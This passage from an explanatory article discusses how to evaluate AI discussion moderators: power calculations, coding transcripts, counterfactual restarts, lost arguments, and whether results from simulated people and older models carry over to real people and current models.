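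The same logic applies to conversations without right answers. Parisi and colleagues had each group meet every condition in random order, so that they could compare each group with itself. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of $d$ standard deviations, they needed

$$G = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

groups, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms for each comparison. In the study with a no-facilitator condition, $d$ was 0.19 and $\alpha$ was 0.025, which gives 264 groups. Only 225 finished, enough to detect a $d$ of about 0.21. The study found no significant gain in agreement, but a smaller one could have escaped it.

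### Reading the transcripts

A score can't show how a moderator produced its effect. To find out, someone has to label each of the moderator's messages and check whether the next reply answers the question. In the high street debate, for example, the moderator might ask, "Which part of the claim about traffic do you dispute?" A debater that replies "Traffic is a crucial issue for both sides" has acknowledged the question without answering it. Two people should code some of the same transcripts separately, as Córdova and colleagues did for 22 per cent of theirs, to see whether the categories are clear.

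Bailey traced ideas from each model's private reflections to its next statement. A developer can do the same with a moderator's questions, but the debater might have raised the idea anyway. To test this, the developer can restart the conversation just before the moderator's message and continue without it. Suppose that, one turn later, 80 per cent of replies address the disputed claim with the message and 30 per cent without it. Two turns later the figures are 50 and 30, and three turns later they are 32 and 30. The message's effect falls from 50 percentage points to 20 and then to 2, so it lasts about two turns.

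Comparing the turns before and after a message is less reliable. In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu and colleagues measured whether agreement rose faster in the five turns after an intervention than in the five before. A moderator often steps in just after agreement has fallen, and agreement might have recovered anyway. The measure also didn't match the final result among competing parties, where the generic moderator had the larger immediate effect (1.75 against 0.59) but the socially intelligent one ended with the larger rise in agreement.

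The reader should also check what the moderated conversation lost, such as an argument that appears only in the runs without a moderator. Parisi and colleagues found no significant change in agreement, their main measure, but one women's charity received 5.5 percentage points less with one kind of facilitator and 3.8 less with the other. Judging from the transcripts, the facilitators may have given unusual proposals more weight by restating them. The p-value was below 0.001, low enough that the number of comparisons, with nine charities and two facilitators, probably doesn't explain the result.

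Some effects may not be visible in a transcript. In the Reddit experiment, the people playing the users rated the GPT-4 moderators higher than observers did for making them cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues conclude that observers miss part of the influence. The players may also have overstated it, and only their later behaviour could show whether they did.

### From simulated people to real ones

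None of these studies tested the same moderator on both people and simulated people, with a no-moderator condition for each. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of models behaved differently from groups of people, including work by Kwon and colleagues in which models missed the dynamics of conflict.

In their own experiment, for example, people sometimes left mid-discussion, so the learned facilitator developed rules for noting who had gone and dropping agreements that were no longer possible. The judge preferred decisions based on these rules in 63 of the 70 cases where it had a preference. The expert prompts had no such rules, and a simulation in which nobody leaves wouldn't have revealed the need for them.

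The size of an effect in simulations may not carry over to people either. In *PROMEDIATE*, the socially intelligent moderator added almost four points of agreement between simulated competing parties, while Parisi and colleagues found no significant gain among people. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and the charity groups had little room to improve because their median agreement score was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. Still, models that readily comply with requests will probably make a moderator seem more effective than it would be with people.

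### From small models to current ones

GPT-5 succeeded and GPT-4o failed, but their groups faced different problems, so the difference in results may not be due to the model. In the city task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task the members' facts pointed to different candidates, so the group had no shared mistake to overcome.

Bailey compares a weaker and a stronger model more directly. Letting the models revise their own instructions after each discussion improved both Qwen3 30B and o4-mini, but Qwen3, the weaker model, improved more. This suggests that help may matter less as models improve, although Bailey did not test a moderator.

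The choice of model also affects how much the moderator writes. When Parisi and colleagues gave three small commercial models the same facilitator prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 226 words per discussion and GPT-5 mini wrote 579. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore produce much longer output from another.

A result from small or older models is worth retesting on current ones, starting with the condition without a moderator, because newer debaters may no longer have the fault the moderator was meant to correct.
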